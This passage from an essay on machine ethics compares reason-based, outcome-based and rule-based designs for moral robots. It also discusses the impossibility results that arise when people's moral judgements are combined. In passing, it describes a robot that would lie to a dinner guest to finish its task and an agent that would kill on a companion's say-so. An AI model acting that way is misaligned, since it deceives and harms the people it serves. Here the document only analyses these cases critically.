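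Voting on conditions is better at identifying justified overrides, and voting on verdicts is slightly better at preventing unjustified ones. A home that considers overriding a competent patient much worse than missing a serious wound has some reason to prefer voting on verdicts, although it would then have no agreed explanation.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered any procedure that turns individual judgements on connected questions like these into group judgements, and asked it to meet three conditions:

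- It accepts any combination of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and consistent.
- It treats everyone equally.
- It settles each question only by people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

They showed that no such procedure can always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers. The three advisers show why. If everyone counts equally and every question is treated the same way, only the number of supporters can matter. Here, "the risk is serious", "the refusal is uninformed" and "do not override" each have two supporters.

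If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three statements, which contradict the policy. If two are not enough, the group rejects all three. To have a complete set of answers, it must then accept their opposites, including "the risk is not serious" and "override", which also contradict the policy.

Any solution therefore has to give something up. Voting on conditions means abandoning the idea that people's views on overriding should settle whether to override. Voting only on verdicts leaves the group without a collective view about the reasons, and letting Ana decide everything sacrifices equality.

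The group could also leave some questions open by accepting a statement only if more than two thirds of the advisers support it. The three contradictory statements could then never all pass. If they did, fewer than a third of the advisers would have rejected each one, so at least one adviser would have accepted all three, which no consistent person can do. With three advisers, this rule requires unanimity, which they do not have on any question here. The robot would therefore need a default, such as respecting the refusal while it seeks more information. That seems the best course if the wound can wait an hour, but it doesn't help if the wound needs treatment sooner.

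### Combining reasons and combining people

Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines the relevant features of a case into an assessment of the options, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. The advisers' vote mixes the two. When advisers vote on verdicts, each of them does the moral aggregation alone, and the vote then combines the results. When they vote on conditions, the vote comes first, and the policy then combines the reasons.

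Many researchers hope that social aggregation can replace moral aggregation, so that a machine could follow what people collectively prefer even if nobody can agree on a moral theory. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this still leaves moral decisions to designers, who have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which procedure to use. Each of these choices affects the outcome.

They illustrate moral aggregation with software that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of an injured, naked child from a news post. Removing it would protect the child's dignity but suppress a historical document. Leaving it up is supported by two reasons, its historical importance and its being in the public domain, and opposed by one, the exposure of the child. If the software requires at least two reasons in favour of an option, it must leave the photograph up. If a single reason against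 an option rules it out, the software may neither remove the photograph nor leave it up. People who agree on every reason can therefore get different verdicts, depending on the rule someone has given the software for combining those reasons.

Social aggregation has its own impossibility result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved half a century before List and Pettit's. It concerns rankings, so it applies when several judges set priorities among reasons. Suppose three judges rank safety, autonomy and privacy for a care robot:

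| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy |
| Judge B | Autonomy | Privacy | Safety |
| Judge C | Privacy | Safety | Autonomy |

Two of the three judges put safety above autonomy, two put autonomy above privacy, and two put privacy above safety. A robot that adopted each majority view would have circular priorities, even though each judge's own ranking is consistent. Arrow showed that with three or more options, every method of combining rankings into one has at least one of four defects: it fails to produce a proper ranking for some sets of views, it can overrule a unanimous preference, it lets the order of two options depend on how people rank a third, or it lets one person's preferences always decide the result.

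Baum and Slavkovik conclude that designers should treat the choice of procedure as a moral decision and defend it openly. This seems right, but social aggregation can still be useful. People who cannot agree on whether safety outranks privacy may still agree on a fair way to decide, and that agreement gives the losing side a reason to accept the result.

### Who should judge

Jahn and colleagues describe the moral advisor in GRACE as the ultimate authority on the system's norms. They say it could be a user, an overseer, a committee of experts, a set of principles from public deliberation, or a mixture of these. They do not choose among these options, and each has a different weakness.

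A user knows her own wishes but may have no right to decide for others. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, under which some matters belong to the individual and should not be put to a vote. Their example is a person who thinks nudity is wrong and wants her phone to block nude images. Other people's opinions should not decide that. But if she wanted a public library's computers to block them, other readers would have a claim to be heard. Sen also proved that no procedure can always respect this private authority while meeting certain other requirements, including never overruling a unanimous preference.

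Large crowds can supply many verdicts cheaply, but a crowd can share a bias. Jahn and colleagues cite Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, which predicted people's verdicts accurately but showed systematic biases. People could also manipulate a society's values to bias the systems that copy them, as Seth Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. A company might find it cheaper to run an advertising campaign about privacy than to change its robot.

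Experts know things that a crowd doesn't, but, as with the driving experts, this knowledge gives them no special authority to decide priorities. Baum and Slavkovik point out, however, that giving everyone an equal vote can mean ignoring differences that matter morally, such as lived experience. For the care home's policy, the views of people who have had treatment against their will might deserve particular attention.

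It may be better to have different people answer different questions than to look for one ideal judge. In the care home, a doctor or nurse who has seen the wound could decide whether the risk is serious, and someone who has talked to the patient could decide whether she understands it. Neither would vote on the other's question, so the dilemma of the three advisers would not arise. A wider group that includes patients should set the policy that both conditions must hold before anyone overrides a refusal, since patients will live under it.

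This division no longer treats people equally on each question, and it makes the result depend heavily on two people. If the doctor exaggerates every risk, no colleague will outvote her. The home would need to record who answered which question and why, and to let the patient or her family appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. If a wound is urgent, that appeal may come only after the doctor has arrived.

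## How reason-based systems compare with outcome-based and rule-based ones

The seven approaches described so far ask different things of people and settle conflicts between reasons in different ways.

| Approach | What people supply | What comes out | What settles a conflict | Did real people take part in the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicists' verdicts | Cases with scored duties, and the right action in each | A principle with a minimum for each duty | The clauses of the principle | Yes, five ethicists |
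| Estimated weights | Verdicts, and the reasons present in each case | A weight for each reason | The higher total | No, a program invented the cases |
| Decided cases | Decisions, each with its reason | A ranking of sets of factors | Earlier decisions, or a person if the case is open | No, only worked examples |
| Corrections | What the agent should have done, and why | Default rules with priorities | The priorities, or else chance or the agent's own choice | No, a program gave the corrections |
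| Care-robot rules | Draft rules and exceptions | Rules with "unless" clauses | The last exception that applies | Yes, experts who repaired the rules |
| Driving principles | Answers in interviews | Three guidelines and a scoring formula | Safety first, or in the formula a weight for each person | Experts gave the interviews, but the formula ran only in simulation |
| Values cards | Interviews, and judgements about which value is wiser | Cards ranked by context | The wiser card | Yes, 500 Americans, but nobody trained a model on the result |

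People took part in four of the seven projects, but mostly to supply or approve the principles. Only the Andersons compared the results of applying a finished principle with the judgments of outside ethicists. Tests against rival designs are even rarer. Dargasz compared her robot with a reward-trained agent, but not with a robot that follows fixed norms. Most of the comparison therefore rests on argument and simple examples.

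### One promise, three systems

Suppose a robot has promised to cook dinner at seven for a friend of its owner. On the way it passes a child drowning in a pond, and nobody else is near. It cannot both try to save the child and keep its promise.

The designers of an outcome-based robot score the possible results, perhaps 100 for a child's life and 5 for a kept promise. If the robot estimates that a rescue has a 90 per cent chance of success, trying is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and walking on is worth 5, so it goes into the water. It would walk on only if the chance of success were below 5 per cent.

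The designers of a rule-based robot give it two norms, "rescue anyone who is drowning" and "keep your promises", and rank rescue first. The robot therefore tries to save the child, however small the chance of success.

To build a reason-based robot, a team asks people about similar cases and records justifications such as "the child would have died, and the dinner could wait". The team uses these to give the robot a rule for each reason and a priority between them. The robot rescues the child, but the promise to cook dinner still counts as a reason, so the robot has grounds to send a message and cook late.

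| | Outcome-based | Rule-based | Reason-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A score for every result, and estimates of the chances | All the norms, and their order | Labels for the relevant facts, and people's justifications |
| What the robot does | Rescues if the chance is above 5 per cent | Always tries to rescue | Rescues, then makes up for the broken promise |
| Defence it can offer | Rescuing had the highest expected score | The rescue norm applied and came first | A child was drowning, which mattered more than dinner |
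| How people correct a mistake | Designers change the scores, and retrain if necessary | Designers rewrite a norm or its rank | Someone states what the robot should have done, and why |

All three robots save the child. The rule-based and reason-based robots act on very similar instructions, with conditions, required actions and an order among them. These instructions differ mainly in where they came from. The designers of the rule-based robot could also add a norm about apologising for broken promises, but they would have to think of it themselves.

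### The case for scoring outcomes

The outcome-based robot copes best when the details change. If two children are drowning and it can reach both, their rescue is worth twice as much. If wading in has a 60 per cent chance of success and running to a jetty for a lifebelt has a 90 per cent chance, it runs to the jetty. The priority "danger to life comes before promises" doesn't help with this choice, because the same life is at stake either way.

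A more refined version, multi-objective reinforcement learning, scores each value separately. The agent that Dargasz used for comparison is based on this method. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the agent one reward function for each value and put the values in a strict order. The agent first gets as much as it can of the highest value, then of the next. At the pond, running to the jetty scores 0.9 for life, wading in scores 0.6 and walking on scores 0, so the robot runs to the jetty. The promise would matter only if two options tied for the highest life score.

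However, if the strict order always puts life first, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving the child outranks any number of promises, just as it does for the robot with fixed norms. The method still handles probability well within a single value, but no longer between values. Designers could restore the trade-off by adding the scores together with moderate weights, but that would combine the values into a single number again.

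Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this design to the two others they examine because separate rewards can stand for different kinds of moral reason. However, they object that the order of values is the same in every situation, whereas the importance of a promise can vary. They also object to how Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues handle the "value of achievement", which represents the agent's own task. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat it as an ethical value and never put it first, but it may rank above other ethical values. A robot with the order "life, achievement, honesty" would lie to the dinner guest whenever a lie helped it finish cooking on time.

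### What one number leaves out

Most reinforcement learning uses a single numerical reward, and Knoks and Slavkovik ask what that number could represent morally. They observe that researchers who build such agents seldom draw on metanormative theory. They name reason-based approaches as the exceptions, citing the work on estimated weights, the precedent model and Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026).

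The reward could be a reason for or against an action, but an action usually has several reasons on each side and gets only one reward. The reward could instead measure how good the action is, but then an action can be good in only one respect. Knoks and Slavkovik compare smoking a cigarette, which is pleasant but unhealthy, with going for a run, which is uncomfortable but healthy. If the pleasure of a cigarette is worth 2 and the damage to health −5, the reward is −3. A harmless but very unpleasant drink might also get −3, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish an unhealthy action from an unpleasant one.

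This matters less if the designers record how they reached the −3, but that record would be a list of reasons that the agent does not use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the deeper difficulty that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale. It proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

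A reward function also defines what is moral for the agent, whatever the designers put into it. Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate this with "Cake or Death", a problem from a 2016 paper by David Abel and colleagues. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, and it can ask a companion before acting. Baking gives a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing gives a reward of 3 if killing is ethical. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, the wrong choice gives no reward and asking carries no penalty. The average reward is then 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once, and (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for asking first. Abel and colleagues considered it a success that the agent learns to ask. But if the companion answers "kill", the agent kills, and under the reward function that is the morally best action.

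Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that the example may be a joke. A reason-based agent could also learn something monstrous from a monstrous judge, but the judge would have to name a fact that counts in favour of killing three people. Anyone who read the agent's rules could challenge that reason, whereas the number 3 alone includes no reason to challenge.

Knoks and Slavkovik criticise the Pac-Man experiment for mixing two standards. The rewards the program inferred from well-behaved demonstrations penalised eating ghosts but also gave credit for playing well. Since no reward represented morality alone, they see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

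### The case for fixed norms

Engineers can read and test a norm before a robot acts on it. Dargasz describes a "normative supervisor" that Neufeld and colleagues added to reinforcement learning. The supervisor receives the relevant facts as true-or-false statements, such as "there is a person on the bridge", and applies rules people wrote in advance, using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It then removes the forbidden actions, and the learning agent chooses among the rest. Designers who want rescue to come before avoiding collisions can state that priority directly, whereas in a reward-trained agent the priority depends on how the rewards add up.

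In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Kevin Baum, Holger Hermanns and Timo Speith give an example of why one might want such norms. A hospital robot is with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough power to help, but not to get back to its charging station afterwards, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. Say it has an 80 per cent chance of saving this patient, but would save 1.5 later patients on average if it recharged now. A robot that maximises the expected number of lives saved would leave this patient and recharge.

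Some ethicists would say that an outcome-based robot acts wrongly if it leaves a dying patient because another action scores higher. Baum, Hermanns and Speith argue that even people who disagree should not want such a robot, because those who saw it leave the patient would stop trusting it. An outcome-based designer could answer that lost trust is also a bad outcome and include it in the scores. Baum, Hermanns and Speith accept that a fully capable moral agent might reason that way, but deny that present machines are such agents. They conclude that people need explicit constraints on the robot, with firm guarantees before it starts work.

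However, the guarantee depends on what the robot knows. The norm "never leave a patient who needs resuscitation" is useless if the robot cannot tell who needs it. The guarantee also covers only situations the designers foresaw. If the norm in the pond example applies only to drowning, the supervisor will not stop the robot from walking past a child trapped on thin ice.

### Explaining a decision

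Jahn and colleagues claim that an inference from reasons is already a justification, because it shows which considerations the system weighed and how it balanced them. They say purely rule-based and reward-based systems cannot provide a justification in the same way. The claim is largely right about reward-based systems. Knoks and Slavkovik call "it maximized the reward" an uninformative defence. They note that people may accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves them a vegan lunch, but would be less ready to accept it from a machine.

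The claim is weaker when the comparison is with rule-based systems. The robot with fixed norms can also give a good answer, such as "She was drowning, and rescue comes before promises." It has no record of why its designers chose that order, but the York group's care-robot rules also lack such a record once they are written in their formal language, even though the group started from reasons.

A more radical proposal is to let a machine decide by any method and find the reasons afterwards. *Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020) compares an opaque AI system with human intuition. Even if Haidt is right that people's reasons come afterwards, society can still check whether those reasons meet its moral and legal standards. Benzmüller and Lomfeld want the same check for machines. An "ethico-legal governor" would take an action that the opaque system proposes and search for a justification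 in a formal version of the relevant laws and norms. Alternatively, a second neural network could learn to produce reasons for the first one's decisions. Benzmüller and Lomfeld think nobody needs to see inside the opaque system if the reasons are good enough.

This would be a useful filter, because the governor could block any action for which it found no justification, but it would not catch a system that applies good reasons selectively, like the nurses who favoured polite patients. The manifesto is also a research plan and contains no tests. Its suggestions for testing include self-driving cars and data from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about unavoidable crashes.

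*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) objects to presenting the output of explanation tools as a system's reasons. A reason explanation requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and whoever gives the explanation should be able to say accurately why the decision-maker favoured an action. Opaque models and the tools for explaining them do not meet these conditions. Users who think they are hearing a system's reasons may rely on it too much. On this view, it would be more honest to report what caused the output.

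The objection has less force against the robot on the bridge or the moral module in GRACE, because their rules actually restrict what they may do. If the robot reports that it was following the rescue rule, the report is accurate but incomplete, because the rules cover only part of the process. A camera still has to recognise that someone is drowning, and in GRACE the original agent chooses among the permitted actions.

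Reasons also matter to people who act on a machine's advice. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that often someone can be responsible for a decision based on such advice only if a human makes it, and that reasons are often the best explanation to give that person. A doctor who sees only "operate: 87 per cent" can follow the advice or ignore it, but if she also sees that the advice is based on a shadow in a scan, she can check the scan.

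### Correcting a mistake

Suppose the outcome-based robot later misses another dinner to fetch a child's ball from the pond, because its designers scored a recovered ball at 6 and a kept promise at only 5. The friend complains, and the designers raise the score for a promise to 7. The robot now leaves balls in the water, but it also walks past a drowning child whom it has a 6 per cent chance of saving, because the attempt is worth 6. It would have tried before the change. Lowering the score for the ball to 4 would have avoided this, but the designers could not tell from the complaint which score was wrong.

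The reason-based robot can learn more from the same complaint if the friend says, "You should have kept your promise, because you had given your word, and it was only a ball." The robot then ranks the promise above the ball and leaves the rescue rule unchanged. An engineer could make the same change to a fixed norm in a rule-based system and run a checking tool afterwards. The advantage of the reason-based system is that the person who suffered from the mistake can correct it herself, in ordinary words.

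That advantage depends on a learning procedure that avoids circular priorities like those of the robot on the bridge. A robot that learns from anyone who complains also needs protection against bad-faith complaints, which a designer who edits the norms can ignore.

### Applying principles to new cases

Dargasz argues that a reason theory applies in any situation where the same relevant facts recur. She calls a system morally robust if morally significant changes in its behaviour are proportionate to morally significant changes in the circumstances. A trivial change, such as a different colour for the drowning child's coat, should make no moral difference to what the robot does. A reward-trained agent may fail this test if every child in its training wore red.

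A robot with a fixed priority passes that part of the test, provided it recognises the child. But the definition also requires behaviour to change when something important changes, and a fixed priority does badly at this. The robot on the bridge puts rescue first whether doing so endangers one bystander or five, a difference that scores would reflect. Reasons therefore help a system ignore irrelevant differences, but ranking them in a fixed order can make it ignore important ones too.

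Knoks and Slavkovik say that agents trained on human feedback cannot reproduce their moral behaviour in new environments. This is a fair worry for small simulated worlds, and Dargasz's reward-trained agent did poorly when she changed its world. The claim seems too strong for language models, since training a model on Anthropic's examples of good advice to users also improved its own behaviour under temptation. But those examples contained a lot of moral reasoning, so the result may support the use of reasons as much as it counts against the claim.

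### Doing without a moral theory

Advocates of reasons also argue that designers can use them without first deciding which moral theory is true. According to Dargasz, designers who use rewards commit themselves to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong, and those who use rules commit themselves to deontology. Since philosophers have not agreed on either theory, she would start from people's practice of citing reasons when they are uncertain about moral theory. Benzmüller and Lomfeld likewise expect a machine that exchanges reasons to accommodate considerations from deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

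But the rival approaches are more flexible than this suggests. A reward can depend on the action as well as its result, so a designer can penalise lying even when a lie does no harm. A consequentialist can also favour fixed norms if she thinks a robot that follows them will do more good than one that calculates the outcomes of each action.

Reason-based systems are also less neutral than they look. Suppose a utilitarian judge thinks that the robot on the bridge may endanger one man to save five people, but may not endanger five to save one. She cannot teach it this, because its priorities don't depend on how many people are at risk unless someone has supplied separate labels for the numbers. But a judge who thinks that rescue always comes first can teach the robot that view.

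### Rewriting reasons as outcomes

A critic might say that the contrast is superficial, because one can rewrite any set of reasons as a ranking of outcomes. Philosophers call this consequentialising. One first describes each outcome so that it includes what the agent did, and then ranks highest whichever outcome the reasons support. Suppose the reason-based robot ought to break a promise in order to rescue a child. Then "the child lives and the robot breaks its promise" scores 1, and "the child drowns and the robot keeps its promise" scores 0. If one scores every other situation the same way, an outcome-based robot will do exactly what the reason-based robot does.

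Dargasz notes that philosophers dispute whether this works for every moral theory. One obstacle is true moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Baum, Hermanns and Speith point out that consequentialist theories do not normally allow them. A ranking of a few options always has at least one option at the top, so a ranking alone cannot show that anything the robot does will be wrong.

Even where the rewriting succeeds, it preserves only the verdicts. *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017), by the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, explains what it loses. The paper describes a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in each context and how combinations of those properties rank. Two theories can differ in these respects and still agree on every verdict. Suppose one theory holds that promises matter in themselves, and another that they matter because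 breaking them destroys trust. If every broken promise destroys some trust, and the first theory gives promises the same importance as the second gives trust, the two will permit the same actions.

Robots built on these two theories would still offer the friend different explanations, and their owners would revise them in response to different arguments. They might also behave differently in a new setting. If the friend had died and nobody else knew about the promise, only the first robot would still have a reason to keep it.

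The rewriting also requires someone to know what the reasons support in each situation before filling in the scores. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, so a short list of reasons with priorities is easier to write and check than a score for every combination.

The critic is right that reason-based machines may do nothing that other systems couldn't also do. If they are better, it is because people can inspect, question and change the reasons the machines act on. This practical advantage would disappear if the list of rules grew too long for anyone to understand.

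### Reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that no general principles govern what people ought to do. He holds that the same fact can be a reason in one context and not in another, and that this variation follows no system. In one of his examples, you borrow a book from a friend and then discover that he stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks that here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's claim. The same fact can also count for an action in one case and against it in another. You usually have a reason to tell a joke if it would amuse someone, but his amusement may be a reason not to tell it if he would be laughing at another person's humiliation.

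If Dancy is right, no fixed ranking of reasons is reliable, because the fact ranked highest may not be a reason in the next case. This is a problem for the normative supervisor and Rodriguez-Soto's strict order as well as for the reason-based systems. A neural network that learns rewards from examples could in principle handle this better, because it can learn that a fact counts for an action when combined with some facts and against it when combined with others. However, it is hard to tell whether the network has learned the right combinations.

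The usual reply is to describe the reason more exactly. "I borrowed this book from its owner" is a reason to return it, and it does not apply if I borrowed the book from a thief. The precedent model does this by splitting the factor for a friend's visit according to whether the friend likes films. Dancy would answer that further exceptions will turn up, such as when the owner wants the book back to burn it.

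An engineer only needs exceptions to be rare enough where the robot works, and a care robot in one person's home will meet fewer of them than a moral philosopher can imagine. But the robot also has to recognize them. The robot childminder, for example, would overlook a fever if nobody had listed fever as a factor. A more cautious robot would ask a parent whenever it detected something unusual, even if the record seemed to settle the matter. Its owners would have to tolerate too many questions at first.

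Another reply is to let the priorities change with the context. Baum, Hermanns and Speith leave this for future work and suggest that it would basically amount to accepting particularism, but that seems to follow only if the changes have no pattern. Keeping a promise to a dying man may come before treating a child's scraped knee, and saving a drowning child before keeping a promise to meet for dinner, but both rankings follow from how much is at stake. A principle can state how the ranking depends on the stakes, and Horty's logic allows priorities to depend on reasons. Without such patterns, it would be hard to explain how people teach morality to children or predict what their friends will find acceptable.

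### Acting on a small chance

Neglecting probability is a more immediate problem for existing systems. Dargasz's robot kept prioritizing rescue even when the odds of success were so poor that it pushed more people into the river than it saved. One remedy is to include the probability in the reason, as in "she is drowning and the robot will probably reach her in time". But someone then has to set a threshold for "probably", and the robot will behave quite differently just above and just below it.

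Baum, Hermanns and Speith have a better answer. Their hospital robot hears that a patient is calling, but not what for. The designers withhold this on purpose, because patients who could declare their own calls urgent might always do so. The robot therefore considers every possibility, and for each one it asks what its principles would require. The strength of the resulting reason is

strength = probability of the possibility × importance of the principle

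The robot adds up the strengths for each option. Suppose its battery is low and it receives a call, either for resuscitation or for a glass of water. One principle, with an importance of 100, requires the robot to answer urgent calls. Another, with an importance of 3, requires it to recharge if the call is not urgent and the battery would not last the trip.

| Chance that the call is urgent | Reason to answer | Reason to recharge | What the robot does |
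|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 | Answers |
| 2% | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 | Recharges |

The robot can also use the calculation to explain its decision. If a nurse asks why it arrived with an almost empty battery, it can report that a 5 per cent chance of an emergency outweighed the need to recharge. Baum, Hermanns and Speith call such explanations a by-product of the decision, although they leave open how a program should turn the calculation into words.

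The reason-based approach gives up the guarantee the paper first sought. In the second row of the table, the robot ignores a call that may come from a dying patient. The paper concedes that nobody could verify that such a robot will always attempt a rescue when there is the slightest hope. It considers this acceptable in many settings, but not for autonomous weapons or trading systems. For those, it argues that fixed norms should override everything else, even if the system sometimes has to stop because it has no permitted option.

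Their final step weakens the guarantee further. The robot adds each option's moral support to its practical usefulness and picks the highest total. In their example, an option with 18 for moral support and 3 for usefulness beats one with 10 for each, by 21 to 20. They chose addition so that a tiny moral difference could not rule out a far more useful option. But if the second option's usefulness rose from 10 to 12, it would win by 22 to 21, despite its much weaker moral support. The robot would then be trading morality against usefulness, which is what critics of outcome-based systems object to.

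Probabilities are not always available. *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness* recommends weighing reasons explicitly partly because agents with limited knowledge may be unable to give an expected value to everything that follows from an action. This is a good argument about choices with effects over centuries, but a weak reason not to estimate probabilities on a hospital ward, where the staff can count how many calls turn out to be emergencies, or on a bridge that the same robot crosses every day.
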